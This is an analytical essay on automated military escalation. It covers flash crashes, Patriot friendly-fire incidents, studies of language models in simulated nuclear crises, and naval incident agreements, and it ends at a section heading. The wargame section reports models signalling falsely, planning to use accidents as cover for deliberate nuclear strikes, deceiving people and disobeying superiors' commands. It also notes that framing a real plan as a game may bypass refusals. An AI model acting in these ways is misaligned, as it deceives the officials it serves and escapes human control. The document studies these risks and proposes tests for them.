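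The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling for several minutes after the pause, so the market began to recover before the original cause had ended.

The five-second pause also covered only the E-mini. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled such trades, but a navy cannot undo the sinking of a ship. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five seconds had worked well but might be too short if a big news event moved the market. That problem is harder for a navy, because the event behind an exchange of fire may be a real attack.

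### The Patriot shootings

Automatic classification can mistake friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that one aircraft had registered as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

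The task force found several faults. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other units and could be largely isolated. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Under those conditions, even a tiny error rate could kill friendly aircrews.

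The crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* records that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and said the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within its procedures and rules of engagement. A person who approves what the software reports may stop very few errors if their orders assume the software is right.

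A third incident came closer to a loop. A Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot, who thought the battery was an enemy one, bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Because both sides belonged to the same military, commanders could establish what had happened and had no reason to retaliate. Two rivals would have had to judge what had happened from the radar tracking and the bombing alone.

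An Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In context, the phrase probably means batteries cut off from headquarters rather than machines without operators. The task force also wanted more human control, but it expected future conflicts to be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft to face at once. Crews have the least time to exercise control in those conditions.

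### A circuit breaker between enemies

A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers, but two hostile navies share no such system. Each knows its own responses but observes the other's only through sensors. If both had agreed to pause after the fifth response, they might disagree about whether it had happened. Neither can switch off the other's weapons, and a missile already in flight would still arrive during the pause.

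The breaker would therefore have to be built into each side's systems. A government could program its boats to hold fire after a set number of automatic responses until an officer allowed them to fire again. In the model, one side's breaker is enough to end the exchange, because the other side's boats fire only in response. In practice, the rival's software might attack during the pause, as RAND's Laird fears. The rival would need to know about the rule beforehand and recognise the pause, perhaps with confirmation over a hotline. A shoot-second rule, which forbids an autonomous system to fire unless fired upon, would prevent some opening shots but wouldn't limit the exchange once one side had fired.

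The pause would have to last until officers had found out what happened, which could take hours. No captain would leave his ship undefended for that long. The rule could let ships keep intercepting incoming missiles and forbid them only from firing at other ships, aircraft and launchers. But the Patriots had labelled two friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, so the same error could allow a fight to continue under this exception.

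Restarting automated systems after a pause also needs a procedure. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that markets follow short pauses with a coordinated reopening, so that traders don't rush to get ahead of each other. Rival navies might agree that both boats withdraw to a set distance before either side turns automatic fire back on. A government that expects to win by shooting first would still have a strong reason to ignore the pause.

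### Whether accidents start wars

The main reason to doubt that a flash war is likely is that major wars have rarely begun by accident. No fighting followed, for example, when Russian jets brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter thinks the Russians probably understood that the United States was unlikely to retaliate for a drone. He contrasts this with an incident in late 2022, when Russian aircraft nearly shot down a crewed British surveillance plane.

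CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* reviewed real operations and found that uncrewed systems can raise the risk of both deliberate and inadvertent escalation, partly because they make new kinds of mission possible before states have settled norms for them.

CNAS (2024) accepts the historical record but doubts that it is a reliable guide to a crisis between China and the United States. It cites the advantage of firing the first missile salvo and the lack of dependable military communications. China seems to treat communication links as a reward for better American behaviour, although they may be most useful when relations are worst. An incident would also probably happen in waters or airspace that China regards as its own, so the two governments would disagree from the start about who had caused it. However, the report also notes that Chinese doctrine strongly emphasises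 keeping "effective control" of a crisis, which is a reason not to let software act without restriction.

Competition could weaken that caution. Horowitz and Scharre argue in their 2021 CNAS report that militaries may hand over to machines decisions they would rather keep, because they fear losing to a faster opponent. Minor accidents, which happen in every operation, could then become catastrophic before people had time to intervene. Wars would also be harder to end if machines fought faster than people could respond.

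People's responses to past accidents have mostly been smaller than the incident that prompted them, or less than 1 in the model's terms. This record is good evidence of how people behave, but weak evidence about exchanges in which software makes the next thirty moves, because no such exchange between major powers is known. The lack of evidence doesn't make a flash war likely, since one would require two rivals that both let software return fire at ships and aircraft, which goes well beyond automatic defence against incoming missiles.

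Pressure to strike first can do harm even without automated systems reacting to each other in a loop. Laird argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden and perhaps decisive attack, and might strike first to avoid fighting from a much weaker position. A president could personally order such a strike because a faulty boat had fired twice. Historians might then classify the war as deliberate, so a short list of accidental wars may understate how much accidents contribute to wars classified as deliberate.

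## How language models signal and escalate in simulated crises

Simulated crises offer some evidence about what happens when software makes every move. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games, totalling 329 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Payne loosely modelled the two states on the Cold War superpowers, giving one better technology and more warheads, and the other a larger army.

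### Announced and actual moves

On each turn a model assesses the situation, forecasts its opponent's next move, and then produces a signal of what it intends to do and an action, which need not match the signal. The model picks from 30 verbal options that run from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gives each option a number that the models never see. All-out conventional war is 100, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, a tactical nuclear strike is 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres is 1,000.

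Both sides in the game move at the same time, and each learns the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. A signal therefore can't warn an opponent about the move it describes, as a diplomatic note or a warning shot can, and affects only the sender's reputation. The models can also make conditional threats about later turns, which are closer to what governments do.

Payne measures credibility in two ways. First, he compares each model's signals with its actions and counts a match when the two are within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's signals and actions matched on 75% of turns, Claude's on 72% and Gemini's on 50%. Second, he has the models rate each other's credibility. Each model receives its opponent's last five pairs of signals and actions, plus a slowly fading record of any nuclear move that went far beyond its signal. Opponents rated the signals of Claude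 and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time, and Gemini's 21% of the time.

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at levels below 200, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later. But the 50-point rule exaggerates the contrast. Every conventional option lies between 3 and 100, so a model that announces limited sanctions (20) and then exchanges artillery fire (60) counts as matching its signal. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action taken also favours Payne's interpretation, because a turn on which Claude announced a nuclear move and backed off falls into a lower group. Across all turns, Claude went well beyond its signal 18% of the time and fell well short of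 it 11% of the time, which is a much weaker tendency towards escalation.

### Nuclear use and deadlines

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure is probably too high because it counts every move at 450 or above, including two options, at 850 and 950, that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. Some of the 20 games may therefore contain no nuclear explosion.

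Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and a simulated accident raised it to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave every nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and told only the side that made the move when such an accident happened.

Nine games had no deadline, only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. The share of games in which it made a move at 450 or above rose from 17% without deadlines to 100% with them. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with deadlines.

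Opponents had come to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, and this expectation became dangerous when the game had a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline game, players were told that success requires decisive nuclear action, and in another that "all options must be considered." Payne also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline applied. That suggests the deadline changed the model's behavior, but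 his list of the nine open-ended games includes no first-strike game.

### Why credible players did not hold back

The games between copies of the same model produced Payne's most surprising claim, that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict.

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First "nuclear" turn | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | 4 | 7 turns |
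| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The column seems to record the first nuclear signal or threat. Payne describes turn 4 of the Claude game as nuclear use, but the column can't record nuclear use in every game, because neither GPT-5.2 player ever went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the Claude game, one player wrote in its turn 5 notes that both sides had entered nuclear signalling, just before it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, so Claude's first strike probably came on turn 5.

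The table covers one game per model, so it only weakly supports a general claim about credibility. The models also played different scenarios. Claude faced a shift in power, GPT-5.2 an alliance dispute, and Gemini a resource race with a deadline. The two GPT-5.2 players were as credible as the two Claude players, yet they went 40 turns without a strike.

A player is credible in this sense if it does what it announces, even when it announces an attack. The Claude players treated each other's threats as credible and tried to outdo them, while the GPT-5.2 players relied on each other's restraint. When GPT-5.2 played other models, its reputation for restraint encouraged opponents to pressure it, at least until a deadline approached.

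The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that de-escalated alone therefore lost territory. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had acted at the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne finds that models earned credibility through action rather than words, but this rule builds part of that result into the game.

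Issuing a threat also carried no penalty. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats that Payne counted, and Claude made 34. The opponent stepped down on the next turn after 27% of 285 such threats. Moves at 450 or above led to a step down less often, though Payne gives the share as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. The mildest move any model made, a return to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suspects that training leaves models able to escalate but not to yield, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the briefings and scoring discouraged concessions. The briefings included warnings that backing down would lose them allies or invite challenges elsewhere, and the territory balance moved against whichever side did less. No humans played,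 so the tournament can't show whether officers under the same rules would have been more willing to concede.

Accidents occurred in 86% of the simulated games, raising the problem of how to tell whether an act was intended. A model could have used its public statement to explain that a move was unintended, but in several of the passages Payne quotes, the models planned to take advantage of the confusion instead. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. A government that used a model to draft its explanation of a real accident would need to check the draft for similar attempts to exploit the accident.

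### Earlier simulations

Concern about escalation by language models began with much weaker systems. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-day game among eight invented nations, with one model controlling all eight in each run. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The game opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

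All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and tended towards arms races. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions appeared as rare outliers in most models.

The scoring makes those outliers hard to see in an average. Elbaum and Panter (2025) explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that actions score from −2, for steps such as opening peace negotiations, to 60 for nuclear escalation, so it takes thirty peace initiatives to cancel one nuclear strike. A high average can therefore come from either two weeks of steady hostility or a single catastrophic action, a difference that would matter to a government.

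*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. Developers train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the test made these goals conflict. It ran 14,400 simulations, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The models sometimes took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and stronger reasoning often raised the risk.

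Xu and colleagues also found that agents could violate a superior's commands, and Fujimoto and Benz report that this extended to nuclear strikes. This failure differs from those in Payne's tournament, where the models had authority to launch and used it. An officer who can say no is a safeguard against a model that recommends force too readily, but not against one that ignores the refusal. Because Xu and colleagues' simulations deliberately set a model's goals against each other, they show that such disobedience is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

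### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the version of Rivera's game that has no opening incident, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and ran each variation ten times.

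| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think through de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The eight nations took about six nuclear actions in ten games with the original prompt and none with the de-escalation instruction. Making the model write out a plan for avoiding escalation reduced it a lot, while general advice about escalation had little effect. The nations still escalated under every version of the prompt. By the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

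Elbaum and Panter chose a model without much safety training as a hard test, but a method that works on a small model in a calm scenario may not work on a stronger one facing a deadline. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A prompt that makes a model gentler could cause it to hold back and lose, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games. A low temperature makes one model's answers more alike but does not make them peaceful. Elbaum and Panter point out that an earlier benchmark found large differences between models even at a temperature of zero.

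### One model, four results

There is less evidence on how models compare with people. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same US–China wargame, which had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and change with the scenario. Payne adds that the models failed to allow for differences between opponents.

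Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran the largest recent test. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which state had the leading role and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in fewer than 2%.

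The answers were unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But in the earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter cite, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. That benchmark measured escalation in general, used older models and asked different questions, so findings about one set of models are a poor guide to how the next will behave.

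The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the rate was 93% when the model was also told to reason only in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction for convenience without suspecting that it affects the advice.

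GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games, counting all moves at 450 or above |
| Payne, deadline | Leads a state that loses if behind at the end | 100% of games, by the same count |
| Touchent | Advises in the last round, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |
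| Jensen and colleagues | Picks one of five options for a real state | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the spread arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A game in the tournament had about 31 decisions on average. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). A model that looks restrained in single answers can therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. The counting method can't explain Touchent's figures, which also come from single decisions. They differ because launching guaranteed victory, nobody could strike back and the prompt never mentioned civilians.

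### From a simulated leader to a real staff

Models may also act differently when a crisis is presented as a game with nothing at stake. Touchent chose the board-game framing because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. A model may launch more readily in a game than it would in real military use, but a real user may get the same behaviour by calling a real plan an exercise.

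Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and no preprint seems to have repeated his tournament with models from mid or late 2026. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues came out in August 2026 but used models from earlier generations. The exact percentages in both studies describe systems that a defence ministry would probably no longer buy. The sensitivity to wording and deadlines is more likely than those percentages to hold for newer models, because it appears across several generations and developers, but nobody has shown that it does.

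In Payne's simulations, models acted as heads of state, though he notes that no one proposes giving them that job. They are more likely to advise a staff. Rivera and colleagues considered this safer but still risky, since people may come to follow the advice with little thought. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI tools outside the nuclear command system can still create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. When a model is an adviser, its rate of nuclear launches matters less than how much its summary or list of options influences the people who read it. None of the three 2026 studies measured that influence.

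### A test for consistent signalling

A government that wanted rivals to trust its signals could test a model before using it in a crisis staff. The test would mainly measure the gap between what the model announces and what it then does or recommends, counted in steps on the escalation ladder rather than in Payne's points. It should report separately how far the model goes beyond its announcements and how far it falls short of them, because an average can hide both errors. Gemini's average gap in the tournament was +14 points and Claude's was +27, but Gemini was far less reliable because its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. The results could be grouped by the announced level rather than the action, since an opponent hears the warning first.

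For the same reason, opponents in the test should receive the signal before they move. Payne already records each model's forecast of its opponent's next action, so a tester could compare the errors in those forecasts with and without an advance signal. If the signal doesn't improve the forecasts, it carries no useful information, even if it is honest. Human officers should make some of the forecasts, since a rival's staff may interpret a message differently than a model does.

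The tester would then repeat the same crisis many times, changing one feature at a time, such as the language, the order of the options, the acting state or the deadline. Somebody has to decide beforehand which changes should affect the model's advice. A state's published doctrine probably should, but the language the model reasons in should not. Runs with simulated accidents would show whether the model reports them truthfully. Some scenarios should reward concessions, so that a refusal to yield can't be explained by the scoring.

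Rare disasters require far more runs than these studies used. If *n* independent games produce no launch, the highest launch rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

Claude never chose strategic nuclear war in its 14 games in Payne's tournament. At 95% confidence, its true rate could still be as high as 19% per game. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 games without a launch, and would have to start again after a significant update to the model.

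A tester has to set separate limits on how inconsistent a model may be and how far it may escalate, because a model that answers consistently can still escalate too far. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most stable escalation answers of any model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers.

Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the bare model. A system used for signalling may contain more than one model. For example, a ministry might use one tool to draft its public warning and another to rank the navy's options. The ministry could then promise restraint in public while the second tool ranked a strike first, without anybody intending to deceive. Testers would therefore have to give both tools the same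 crisis and compare their outputs.

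## Rules for close encounters at sea and in the air

A government can test how its own software behaves, but a rival captain can judge that software only by what the patrol boat does. Navies have had agreed rules for such conduct since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). The negotiators had crewed ships and aircraft in mind, and some of their definitions require a crew.

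### The 1972 agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and aircraft of both sides made threatening passes, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The naval historian David Winkler, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, traced the incidents to the Soviet naval build-up after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

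*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the agreement's terms. On the high seas, ships of the two navies must remain well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations. A ship watching another must not risk a collision or "embarrass" it, a nautical term for getting in its way. Ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. Nor may they launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges. Aircraft commanders must approach with "the greatest caution and prudence", and may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

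Other clauses require the two sides to share information. Ships use internationally recognised signals to announce what they are about to do, such as launching aircraft. Each side normally gives three to five days' warning of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

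The agreement set up a committee to consider fixed minimum distances, but the two navies never adopted any, so "well clear" remains a matter of judgement. The agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving them out.

### How well it worked

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged INCSEA a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). CNAS, citing his study, concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. According to FAS, John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was speaking for one of the navies concerned, and some of the improvement may have come from better relations in the 1970s.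 But incidents remained rarer after relations worsened, which suggests the agreement helped.

In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the USS *Harlan County* was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and that two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement, due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could then claim the United States had broken the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like the American ones. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment.

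The reviews also changed what crews did. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

CNAS counts Soviet "shouldering" of American warships in the 1980s as a violation of INCSEA. In the best-known case, in February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS *Yorktown* and USS *Caron* in the Black Sea. That case is less clear than CNAS suggests, because INCSEA covers the high seas and the American ships were off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. The United States had sent them to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters peacefully. Both governments acted deliberately, and a rule about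 safe distances could not have settled the underlying legal dispute. They settled it in September 1989 with a joint statement on the law of innocent passage.

### What later agreements added

The United States and the Soviet Union extended the approach beyond the high seas in their 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. Raynova explains that the agreement deals with four dangers: unintended entry into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, interference with command and control networks, and disruption in agreed "special caution areas". It lists radio frequencies for contact between ships, aircraft and ground units. Forces that stray across a border must take account of the other side's instructions and either leave or go to a place it designates. If they go there, the other side must look after them and let them contact their own officials.

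In Asia, consultations came before detailed rules. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* records a January 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese defence ministries to hold meetings on maritime safety, but it set no detailed rules for manoeuvring. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land on Hainan Island.

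In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). The code is voluntary. It provides common radio procedures and signals, and lists actions that a prudent commander should avoid. Later that year the United States and China signed a memorandum on encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. These texts draw heavily on the international collision regulations (COLREGS).

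Dangerous encounters continued. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 another cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that Beijing deliberately raises the perception of risk to discourage American operations near its coast. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who led the CNAS study, sees these waters from the American side, while China regards the American ships' presence as the provocation. On either view, a safety rule does little when one side wants the other to feel at risk.

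The US–Soviet bargain was also more even than one with China would be. Each navy operated near the other and had complaints that only the other could remedy. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes an INCSEA with China partly by contrasting China with the Soviet Union, whose fleet operated around the world. It also argues that COLREGS and regional arrangements already provide enough rules. Many vessels in recent confrontations aren't naval ships anyway. ACLED, which collects conflict data, reports that China's coast guard, maritime militia and fishing fleets have often used water cannon and dangerous manoeuvres against Philippine and Vietnamese vessels.

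### A collision outside the definitions

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, and one struck its propeller, according to the United States. US forces then brought the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control during a sharp manoeuvre. Shugart writes that the Russian actions would have violated INCSEA if the MQ-9 had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "military manned" craft, so its rules on approaching and endangering aircraft did not protect the drone.

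Ships have a similar problem, because INCSEA and Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea both require a warship to have an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a funder's account of the CNAS project, explains that the 2014 US–China memorandum defines a military vessel using both Article 29 and a paragraph of CUES, which together seem to exclude uncrewed ships. An uncrewed boat might still count under INCSEA as a naval auxiliary, a category with no crew requirement, but a rival could easily dispute that. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel at all.

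Shugart points out that under the 2014 memorandum, China and the United States should not board or salvage each other's military vessels without explicit consent. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby. The United States called the glider a sovereign vessel and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. If the memorandum excludes uncrewed craft, the United States could not have relied on its salvage clause.

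The negotiators of 1972 had no reason to expect that the word "manned" would matter. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS report describes an earlier example of the same problem. Governments a century ago correctly foresaw dangers in new weapons such as poison gas and air-delivered bombs, but often wrote rules that did not fit the forms those weapons later took.

A simple amendment could define "ship" and "aircraft" to include any craft that a party's armed forces operate, whether or not anyone is aboard. CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the MQ-9 collision, but with this clause in place the United States could have protested that Russia had broken a specific promise.

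### The rules of conduct without a crew

Some INCSEA clauses would apply to the patrol boat with little change once the definitions covered it. One is the duty to keep clear, because both sides can track where a boat goes. Software may do this better than a human crew, since CNAS identifies human error as the most common cause of collisions at sea. But COLREGS also require a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* lists round-the-clock lookouts as one precaution that an uncrewed vessel cannot take. Cameras and microphones might meet the purpose of the rule, but states would have to agree that they do. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but those dates have since slipped.

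"Well clear" would also need a number, because a programmer has to enter a value. If two boats approach head-on at 30 knots each, they close at about 31 metres a second and cover a 500-metre gap in about 16 seconds. Software can turn the boat within that time, but a remote operator would have to notice the danger, decide what to do and send the command over a link that adds delay. The fixed distances that the INCSEA committee considered may therefore suit machines better than they suited captains.

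A fixed distance is easy to exploit. If the northern boat always turns away at 500 metres, a few southern fishing vessels could herd it off the reef without breaking any rule. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system to see how it has been programmed, much as air forces fly towards a border to see which radars switch on. Governments might agree on a minimum distance but keep the direction and timing of their boats' turns secret.

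To comply with the duty not to hinder formations, a vessel has to recognise one. An officer who sees a carrier turn into the wind knows that it is about to launch aircraft and will hold its course. A navigation program can learn this too, or read the signal the carrier displays. It is harder to tell what counts as a formation when the vessels in it are uncrewed. If a hundred small boats spread over twenty miles count as one, their owner gains a claim to a large stretch of open sea, but otherwise a rival would be free to drive through them. The existing texts don't settle the question, and states would probably have to set a maximum area for a formation.

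Signals work only if somebody can receive and answer them. A warship can call an uncrewed boat on a standard radio frequency, but the boat may carry no voice radio, or may pass the call to an operator who needs a minute to reply. Shugart notes that the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) provides no way to communicate with uncrewed systems. A dedicated frequency would help, as would lights or broadcasts that identify an uncrewed craft. Without these, a captain may think a boat is about to attack when it is silent only because it has no radio.

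The ban on shining searchlights at a ship's bridge protects the people steering. An uncrewed boat has no bridge, but a bright light or laser can blind its cameras, and jamming can cut its link to shore. The 2014 memorandum warns against shining a laser at personnel but gives no guidance on sensors or control channels. Raynova found that most INCSEA agreements after the early ones go further and forbid lasers that endanger a crew's health or damage equipment. That rule would cover burning out a camera, but perhaps not dazzling it for ten seconds.

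The 1989 agreement comes closer to what uncrewed systems need. A side that detects interference with its command networks may tell the other, which must stop the interference if it finds that its own activities are the cause. If this rule covered data links, the boat's owner could notify the other side before concluding that the jamming was the first step of an attack. Such a rule would be hard to negotiate, because jamming is one of the cheapest ways to stop a drone and militaries may not want to give it up. The agreement is less useful for craft that stray across a border. It defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" a ship, aircraft or unit, and its procedure depends on somebody aboard being able to follow instructions, so it wouldn't work for a drone that has lost its link and can't be told where to land.

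Advance notice and the exchange of incident reports don't require a crew, although reports may become harder to share if the explanation for an incident lies in secret software. The annual review could work better, because a navy that conceded a complaint about its uncrewed patrol boats could change the whole fleet's behaviour with a software update. When Soviet practices stopped in the early 1980s, admirals had to pass new orders to hundreds of captains and make sure they obeyed. Easy updating makes threats from such boats less credible, but it also makes a promise to correct their behaviour easier to keep, as long as the other side can observe what they do afterwards.

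Few of these rules help underwater. INCSEA does not cover encounters between submarines, and that gap would include uncrewed submarines, which are hard to see and can receive few signals. According to Founders Pledge, participants in the CNAS workshop repeatedly brought up undersea systems, although the project focused on air and surface craft.

### Radar as a threat

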